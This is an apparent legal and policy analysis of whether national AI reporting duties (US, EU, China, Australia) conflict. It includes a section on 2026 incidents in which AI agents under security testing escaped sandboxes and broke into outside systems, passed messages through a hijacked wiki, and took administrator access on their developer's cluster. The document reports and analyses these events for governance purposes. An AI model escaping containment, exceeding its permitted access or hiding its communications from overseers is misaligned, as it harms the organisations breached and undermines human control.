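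Suppose an American company trains a model in Norway and sells it in Germany. The United States could demand a report because the company is American, Norway because the data centre is there, and the EU because the customers are in Germany.

The grounds differ in how easily a company can escape them. It can avoid a duty tied to sales by not selling, and one tied to territory by training somewhere else, but it can't change its nationality without reorganising the whole business. Read literally, the *Hartford* test treats a company as able to obey two conflicting laws if it can leave one of the markets. But a judge might well not count leaving the EU as a way to comply, because the company would give up some 450 million potential users.

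Governments and companies can also disagree about how far a country's legal authority extends. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act governs the conduct of American developers.

An American state's disclosure law can also be struck down for interfering with the federal government's conduct of foreign affairs. The Supreme Court struck down a California law on that ground in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The law required insurers doing business in the state to disclose old policies sold in Europe, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. A state AI law that demanded foreign companies' records could run into the same problem even if no foreign law forbade the disclosure. SB 53 is aimed at developers' own safety practices, so its risk looks small.

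### The cloud-customer proposal

In January 2024, eight months before it proposed the rule for developers, the Commerce Department proposed the American reporting rule most likely to cause a true conflict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies report on their foreign customers. It covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Suppliers would have given customers' details to a government foreign to those customers, which many secrecy laws exist to prevent.

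Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of the customer or substantially controlled it. They would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The proposal set no compute threshold. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later and update them.

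The duty to report depended on "knowledge", which included having reason to believe. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report if it has reason to believe that the start-up will spend the credits on such a model.

Each report had two parts, one on the customer and one on the training run. The first listed names, addresses, the ultimate owner, email and telephone details, means of payment including the card or wallet number, and the IP addresses used to manage the account, with the date and time of each use. The second listed the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the model of chip, the customer's methods for protecting the weights, and any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed the weights or source code. A cloud company may not know how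 a customer protects its weights, so it would often have had to ask.

The proposal covered foreign resellers indirectly, through the American providers whose computing capacity they resell. It required each provider to make its resellers verify customers and report training runs, and to suspend any reseller that failed to correct a violation. Suppose a German laboratory that has never dealt with an American company signs a contract with a French reseller on 1 March for a run that meets the conditions. The reseller must report the run to its American provider by 16 March, and the provider must pass the report to Commerce by 31 March. If Commerce asks for more information, the provider has 15 days to reply.

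The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies from its definition of a provider, after commenters objected that covering them would exceed the President's order. The definitions do not settle whether a subsidiary in Ireland that resells its parent's capacity would still have counted as a foreign reseller. Providers with good anti-abuse programmes could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the reports on training runs. Allied countries got no special treatment, since a foreign customer was anyone who was not a US person.

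Industry objected early, when the Department asked for ideas in 2021 and received 21 comments. Some warned that foreign customers would move to cloud companies based elsewhere, and others asked the government not to upset its negotiations with foreign countries over data flows. Several wanted the rule to respect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But many wanted it to help American investigators reach domain-name records that had become harder to get since the GDPR.

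When the full text appeared, the i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about its effect on users worldwide who value data privacy. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Lost customers and damaged trust are real harms, but only the objection about the GDPR concerns a conflict of law.

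The proposal seems to have stalled. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in FR Tracker's automated index of federal rules, links no final rule to it. That is weak evidence by itself, but in January 2025 President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to collect training reports. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump issued on 19 January 2021, so the government could revive them without the training reports.

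### European privacy and blocking laws

Whether the French reseller would have broken European law depends on which parts of the report it filled in. The GDPR protects information about identifiable people, so it would apply if the report included the names of individual owners, a contact person's email address or an individual's IP addresses. It would not apply to a report containing only the company's name, the number of operations, the dates and the chip model, which are not personal data.

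Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. But the article still lets a company use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad. The transatlantic data-transfer agreement might cover the reseller's transfer to its American supplier, if the supplier had signed up to it.

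Otherwise the reseller would need one of the exceptions in Article 49, and none fits well:

- A person can consent explicitly after a warning about the risks, but can also refuse or withdraw consent later.
- A company can rely on important reasons of public interest, but EU law or the law of a member state must recognise that interest. American national security is not enough.
- A company can rely on its own compelling legitimate interests, but only for transfers that are not repetitive and concern few people, and it must inform the data protection authority.

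The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had tried to respect international obligations, reasoning that either "the specific information requested is not protected" or exemptions applied. This was right for information about the training run but optimistic for customers' personal details. A breach of the transfer rules can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, so a European reseller might reasonably have refused to send those details and lost its supplier as a result. That would have come close to a true conflict, though US law would have put pressure on the reseller through its contract rather than by a direct order.

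The trouble came from combining two purposes. The Commerce Department wanted payment details and IP addresses to catch hackers. To learn about large training runs, a government needs the company's name and the amount of compute, but usually not login times.

The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with certain foreign laws, but only those listed in its annex, which are American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. It can't apply to a training report unless the EU adds an American AI law to the annex. The EU has the power to do so, but that would be a hostile step against an ally.

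France has a broader blocking law, the one at issue in *Aérospatiale*. As the U.S. Supreme Court quotes it, the law forbids anyone from requesting or disclosing "economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical" information that could serve as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. It makes an exception for treaties and applicable laws.

The French law covers almost anything a training report might contain, so the purpose of the report matters more than its content. A detailed answer to a regulator that suspects a violation is probably evidence for a proceeding, while a routine notice that a run will start in March probably is not. The American magistrate in *Aérospatiale* noted that France did not seem to have enforced the law strictly, which helps explain why American judges have often given it little weight.

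### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law protects the owner of a secret, so a developer can report its own secrets to a regulator without breaking that law. A report may break it by disclosing somebody else's secret, such as a chip supplier's unreleased design or a cloud customer's security arrangements. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows disclosures that EU or national law requires or permits. A US government demand does not obviously qualify, so a European cloud company that passed on a customer's secrets without permission could be sued for damages.

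Contracts raise the same issue in a milder form. Confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures "required by law", and it can be unclear whether that includes foreign law. The parties can fix this by adding a sentence that says it does, so the problem does not seem to be a true conflict of laws. Old contracts could still cause trouble for a few years if customers refuse to amend them.

### Data stored in China

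Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is much harder to work around. It forbids organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The ban is not limited to a list of sensitive subjects, so it covers even a training report that is only a table of dates and operations, if the data is stored in China and the recipient counts as a law-enforcement body.

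Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model in Europe that was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the AI Office asks for training records stored on a server in Hangzhou. The AI Office can fine the laboratory if it refuses, but China can fine it for handing over the records, because Article 36 of China's Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign law enforcement bodies. The AI Office is a regulator rather than a police force, but a cautious Chinese lawyer would probably assume the restriction applies because the office can investigate and punish. It is less clear whether the restriction covers the short compute notice that a provider must file on its own initiative, because Article 36 begins with foreign requests for data.

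This would be a true conflict under *Hartford* if the Chinese authorities withheld approval, though they could quickly resolve it by approving the report. Either way, it is little evidence of whether allied countries' reporting rules fit together, since China does not share the allied standards.

### American export controls and secrets

Among allies, the most serious obstacle to reporting is US export controls, which restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to foreigners, including governments. They cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, but generally not information that a company has published, such as its safety framework. They probably don't cover the amount of compute used in a training run either, because that figure is unlikely to help anyone build a controlled item.

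A report is more likely to fall under export controls when it includes technical detail from safety tests. Working attack code, or a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen more dangerous, could need an export licence, and so could model weights. The GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a January 2025 rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. No reporting rule described so far routinely calls for weights.

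Classification law adds a stricter limit. If a developer tests a model with a US agency, the results may contain classified information, which the developer cannot lawfully give to the AI Office without permission. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A model's detailed answer about warhead design could therefore fall under the Act, although a report that the model failed the nuclear test normally would not.

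Events in June 2026 brought allies close to a true conflict. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

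The restriction also applied to foreign governments, Newman reported in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to get access to Mythos.

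The Commission had meanwhile been pressing for its own access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as promising to obtain access to Mythos, "if needed", once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and fine a provider that refuses access.

The US government lifted the export restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Commission's powers began 33 days later, so the two did not overlap. If they had, Anthropic could have faced a European fine for refusing access and American charges for granting it.

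Even with an overlap, there might not have been a true conflict. The order required a licence, which Commerce could have granted for the AI Office. On 26 June, Commerce did exempt some trusted partners. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to bring remote access under export control. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

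But a company can't wait for a court to decide. The letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic disabled the models the same day. It would presumably have refused a demand from the Commission too.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that the order sorted people by nationality rather than by threat, so it shut out allied defenders but not American criminals. A rule based on nationality also shuts out every foreign regulator, because its officials are foreign nationals.

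### What the AI Office may pass on

Secrecy rules also bind the regulators that receive reports. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only the data they strictly need. These protections cover documentation from developers of general-purpose models, including models with systemic risk.

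The article allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without such an arrangement, the AI Office should refuse a Californian official's request for a developer's unpublished model report. The confidentiality rules in the 2024 BIS proposal would have had a similar effect.

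These restrictions usually mean that the developer has to file twice, because the regulators can't share its report, but they do not put it in a true conflict. Article 78 does not stop a company from sending its own report to a second government. It may even make a true conflict a little less likely, because an American licensing officer deciding whether a developer may show technical details to the AI Office will want to know who else could see them, and Article 78 limits who can.

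### How much of the conflict is real

At least between allies, few of the feared conflicts are true ones, in which one country demands a report that another forbids. A report that gives the company's name, the compute, the dates and a general account of the safety tests does not clearly break any of the laws discussed here unless the data is in China. The obvious differences between the rules, in their deadlines, forms and thresholds, are cases of duplication or divergence rather than conflict.

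Companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to its questions about AI agents that hacked other companies. American law did not stop the two companies from answering, though they may have left some information out.

The risk lies mostly in personal details of customers, dangerous technical findings, and direct access to the model. Governments can leave out the personal details with little loss. The other two are harder to leave out because they are what a safety regulator may most need when something has gone wrong.

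Comparing statutes in pairs will also miss some of the danger, because restrictions can change quickly. In May 2026, BIS opinions allowed foreigners to use a model remotely. A letter overrode those opinions in June, and the restriction it imposed was gone by July.

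## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the question of who had to be told

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Most were taking security tests when they reached systems they had no permission to enter. The companies, victims and regulators involved were in several countries, so these cases are a good test of whether overlapping reporting duties conflict in practice.

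### Five incidents and their dates

- In July, OpenAI's agents left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Between April and July, three Anthropic models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests.
- In May, Google's Gemini got into three companies' websites during a test run by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.
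- Also in May, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages.
- On 19 June, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Breach | Developer knew | Victim told | Government told | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
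| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | EU AI Office | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | 27 July | – | 30 July |
| Gemini | May | Late July | – | – | 19 September |
| RubyGems | May | – | – | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September, from researchers |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September |

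A dash marks a missing date.

The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of the company's teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its models to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day later, so a deadline that runs from the developer's discovery could hardly have produced a faster notice.

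Anthropic reviewed its test runs only because OpenAI had published. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs. It began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the following day. When Anthropic published on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

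Google took much longer to disclose. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July, and that the four then disclosed separately, Google last. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading developers without a disclosed lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It spoke only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays press reports, says Google saw the episode as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment because the model stopped each time. Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but published them anyway. The two companies thus made opposite choices about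 similar incidents, and no regulator had told either which choice was right.

### Did any incident meet the American definition?

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force during 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, so the answer for California holds for them too.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the definition to the Hugging Face incident. The three categories that require actual harm do not apply, which leaves only a model's deception of its developer. They think the behaviour arguably fell outside what the test was designed to provoke, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They are less sure about deception, since an agent that uses every available means to finish a task is not necessarily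 hiding anything. They think the required increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show because the damage was limited.

OpenAI's August account makes the case for reporting somewhat stronger than it appeared in July. Its agents had communicated through channels they were not supposed to have and had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, so it would be awkward to argue that the incident revealed no added risk. But SB 53 requires deception, and breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the person who put it there. The law probably did not require a report, though a lawyer could argue that it did.

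The other four cases are weaker. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and for most of each run the models believed the real systems were part of the exercise. A model with that false belief is hardly deceiving its developer. The same is true of Gemini, according to Google. The Medicare agent was doing ordinary research rather than taking a test of deception, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. The facts of the RubyGems case are in dispute. OpenAI says that its agents did harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they tried to exploit security flaws.

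*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a review of the year's cases published on 30 November, also concludes that no breakout has clearly met the state-law threshold.

### Did any meet the European one?

Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. All five cases are doubtful under that wording alone. Nobody died, no hospital or power grid stopped working, and the known damage to property consists of stolen credentials, copied data and the cost of cleaning up.

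The Code of Practice goes further by covering serious cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta add that non-binding Commission guidance also treats such breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, so the practical question for them is how bad a breach must be to count.

The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case, because the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. The Code's five-day deadline, if counted from 20 July, would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report. Anthropic's worst incident, in which a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, is a plausible second case. The Medicare agent retrieved non-public data from a government server, but the Australian government described the data as not particularly sensitive. The server was also outside Europe, and the Act's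 definition is unclear on whether harm abroad counts. Gemini's entries and the RubyGems episode look least likely to qualify, unless more damage comes to light.

The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which fall under a separate reporting article, interprets the same definition broadly in some respects and narrowly in others. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that an indirect causal link between the system and the harm is enough. But another firm, A&O Shearman, notes that an infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale.

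### The dispute over testing before release

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but that does not settle whether it had to. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A cautious company may therefore file whenever it is in doubt.

The main argument that OpenAI had no duty to report rests on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development until a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the most consequential AI security incident so far therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The facts partly support this view. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the duty to report incidents applies to models on the market,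 as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue instead that the incident was reportable, but warn that future ones may not be. The strongest support for their view is that the research model did not act alone. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover new tests of a product already on sale.

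Real-world testing stays under the Act despite the exemption, and MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure what this means for a model that escapes a supposedly sealed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as something a company does to gather data outside the laboratory. This suggests a deliberate choice, and OpenAI did not choose for its agents to reach Hugging Face, although one could argue that the test became a real-world test when they did.

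On balance, the released model's part in the attack gives the AI Office a reasonable claim to a report. The claim would be much weaker if the research model had acted alone. Future incidents are likely to involve only unreleased models, since companies usually test their most capable models before release. The answer may also differ between models in a single disclosure. One of Anthropic's three models was an internal research model, but the other two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were named products, so for those two it matters whether the tests took place before or after release.

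### The AI Office's first steps

The AI Office had known about some of these cases for weeks before it used its new powers. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty as covering only its worst cases.

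Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a related incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and left about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to each other. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that the Commission had confirmed a report but would not say when it arrived. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks by a Commission spokesperson, who warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". If the report exists, its date matters because the Act requires reporting "without undue delay" and the agents had occupied the wiki in the spring.

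In October the Commission moved from contact to formal requests for information. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient.

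On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. People familiar with the plan said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That charge might be easier to bring than one of failing to report, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The companies would presumably cite the research exemption again.

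The reported plan names OpenAI and Anthropic, which published their incidents within days of understanding them, but not Google, which waited to disclose until a newspaper called. There may be good reasons for leaving Google out, such as the greater damage in the other two cases, but other companies could easily draw the wrong lesson, that they are better off not disclosing incidents promptly.

### Australia finds an email

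In the Medicare case, the victim was a government without a frontier AI reporting law. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. Twenty-nine days later, at 2.42 am, it wrote to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

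Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, so OpenAI was responsible for most but not all of the delay. Officials also worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the company had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That story dates the breach to 18 July, but the released documents and OpenAI put it in June. Albanese announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges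 and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded, conceding that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Altman did not attend, which Pearlman saw as a way to limit publicity (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The government has set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

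Stricter foreign laws might not have helped Australia much. If the breach had clearly been a critical safety incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, counting from 12 August. That is two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and foreign governments are not among the bodies the state may share it with. A European report would have gone to the AI Office and perhaps to authorities in member states. None of these frontier AI laws clearly requires a developer to warn the organisation its model broke into, or that organisation's government.

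### Conflict or gap

There is no sign in any of these cases that one country's law stopped a company from reporting to another country. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to European regulators and published a long account of it in the United States. Google did not say that a secrecy law had prevented it from disclosing. The delays came from late detection, slow internal reviews and a belief that no reporting duty applied.

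The cases show gaps in both the EU's rules and the American state laws, and the gaps overlap. The EU, at least through its Code, asks for reports of serious cyber breaches even when nobody is hurt, but may exempt models still in testing. The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but don't require a report unless there is an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception. An unreleased model that hacks a company without injuring anyone can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. The Hugging Face incident was close to this case, and would have matched it almost exactly if GPT-5.6 Sol had not been involved.

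All of these laws also rely on the developer to notice an incident, a second weakness that shorter deadlines would not have fixed. Hugging Face and the RubyGems researchers raised the alarm before OpenAI did, and the companies found the breaches by Anthropic's models and the Medicare agent only when they reviewed old records.

Arnold and Llerena would close the first gap by requiring companies to report events that reveal something unexpected about a model's capabilities or a company's safeguards, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would let companies send a short notice first and a full report later. They object that under the present definition, a company often has to investigate before it knows whether deception or a raised risk was involved, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

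An expert quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) objects that badly designed rules could discourage companies from coming forward voluntarily. The events of that summer give this objection some support, since OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. But under the same voluntary system, Australia waited 29 days for an email and the public waited seven weeks for Google's disclosure.

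## What the shared international standards say about reporting

The shared international standards on frontier AI contain almost nothing about training reports. These standards are a G7 code of conduct, an OECD questionnaire, commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul, a Council of Europe treaty, an ISO standard and two declarations from the autumn of 2026. None of them sets a compute threshold or calls for developers to tell anyone that a training run is about to start. A national rule that requires such notice would therefore conflict with very little in them.

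Governments have more common ground on safety policies, test results and incidents. Most of their agreement so far is on principles, such as whether developers should disclose serious incidents. There is less agreement on what a report should contain, including what counts as an incident, and on who can read it. Access matters most for information that is too sensitive to publish.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD questionnaire

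The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) and the EU endorsed the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, the same day that President Biden ordered the American training reports. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. About 50 countries have joined a group that supports the Hiroshima process.

Under the code, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. They should also disclose their risk-management policies and "work towards" sharing information with other companies, governments and researchers about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The code sets no deadline, does not define an incident and names no authority to receive the information.

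In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in seven parts. It publishes each organisation's answers and asks for yearly updates, but does not check their accuracy. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. Many of the other respondents do not build frontier models. The questions mostly concern a company's general practices, so the answers are closer to a Californian safety framework than to a report on one model.

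The OECD has gone further in specifying what counts as an incident and what a report should contain. Its 2024 definition of an incident covers events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", a term governments can use for near misses. In 2025 it proposed a common form for reporting incidents, with 29 items, seven of them mandatory.

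That definition closely resembles the list of serious incidents in the EU's AI Act. It also resembles the definition that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adopted for a mainly Chinese group of experts at the World Internet Conference, which gives the same examples of harm except environmental damage. The three American state laws differ by leaving out most ordinary harm to property or rights. The EU's definition is therefore closer to the one in a report written largely in Beijing than to the one in California's law. The Chinese report does not represent any government's position, so the resemblance only suggests that a common definition is possible.

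### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four joined later. The signatories include the main American developers, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves. By METR's count, 12 had published such a framework by the end of 2025.

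They also promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they should still give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments.

This home-government approach is the closest thing to a shared rule on who may read a sensitive report, and it favours the few countries where frontier developers are based. The AI Act instead gives the AI Office access because a model is on the European market, wherever its developer is based. A company can satisfy both by reporting twice. But if governments adopted the home-government approach as the general rule, the EU would depend on the US government for test results on most of the models Europeans use. The approach also would not have helped the Australian government after the Medicare breach.

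In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks. Two and a half years later, the declaration that companies and governments signed in Paris in November 2026 still contained no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

### A treaty and two kinds of technical standard

The only treaty among the shared instruments is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The EU, the UK and the US signed the convention on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025. A signatory is bound only if it also ratifies the convention, which takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

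Even then, the convention would not produce training reports. It requires governments to have a system for assessing and documenting the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, while each country chooses how to address the risks from other companies. National security is exempt, and so is most research on systems not yet available for use. The reporting duty falls on governments, which must, within two years of joining, tell the other parties what they have done to comply.

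ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate pays an outside auditor to check its procedures, including its plan for telling users about incidents and its record of what it must report to others. The standard itself creates no reporting obligations, so a developer could hold a valid certificate and report nothing to any government if it had correctly established that no law required a report. The standard is still useful to regulators, because a company with a working procedure is more likely to notice that a reporting deadline has started.

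The European standards have more legal force. The EU's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised" standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply replace them, because it covers how an organisation manages its own objectives, while the Act is concerned with how a product affects people's health, safety and rights. The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October.

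Most of the European standards cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or medical devices, rather than frontier models. Until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, the Act lets developers rely on the Code of Practice. If the standards bodies write one, and ISO and CEN agree on a common text as they often do in other fields, it could become the first detailed report format with both international status and legal effect in a large market.

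### Testing the same model in several countries

Test results are useful to a foreign regulator only if it can tell what they mean. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has no power to demand anything from developers.

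In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, or the techniques hosts use to run a model more cheaply, could change the results.

A second exercise tested two models in ten languages, from Cantonese to Telugu. The models' safeguards worked somewhat less well in other languages than in English. The testers also found that when another AI model did the scoring, people still had to check it. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents on data leaks, fraud and hacking. An agent can finish its task and still do something unsafe along the way, so the testers had to read the steps as well as the outcome. In the hacking tests, settings such as the number of attempts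 affected the score.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Both rates are correct, but if Britain and Japan both set a reporting threshold of 50% without specifying the number of attempts, the same model could be reportable in one country and not the other.

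The exercises therefore support a fairly modest common report that states the number of attempts, the tools, the language and the scoring method next to each result. They do not show that institutes would reach the same verdict on a dangerous model, because the three exercises were mainly about how to test and did not use the most capable models of the time.

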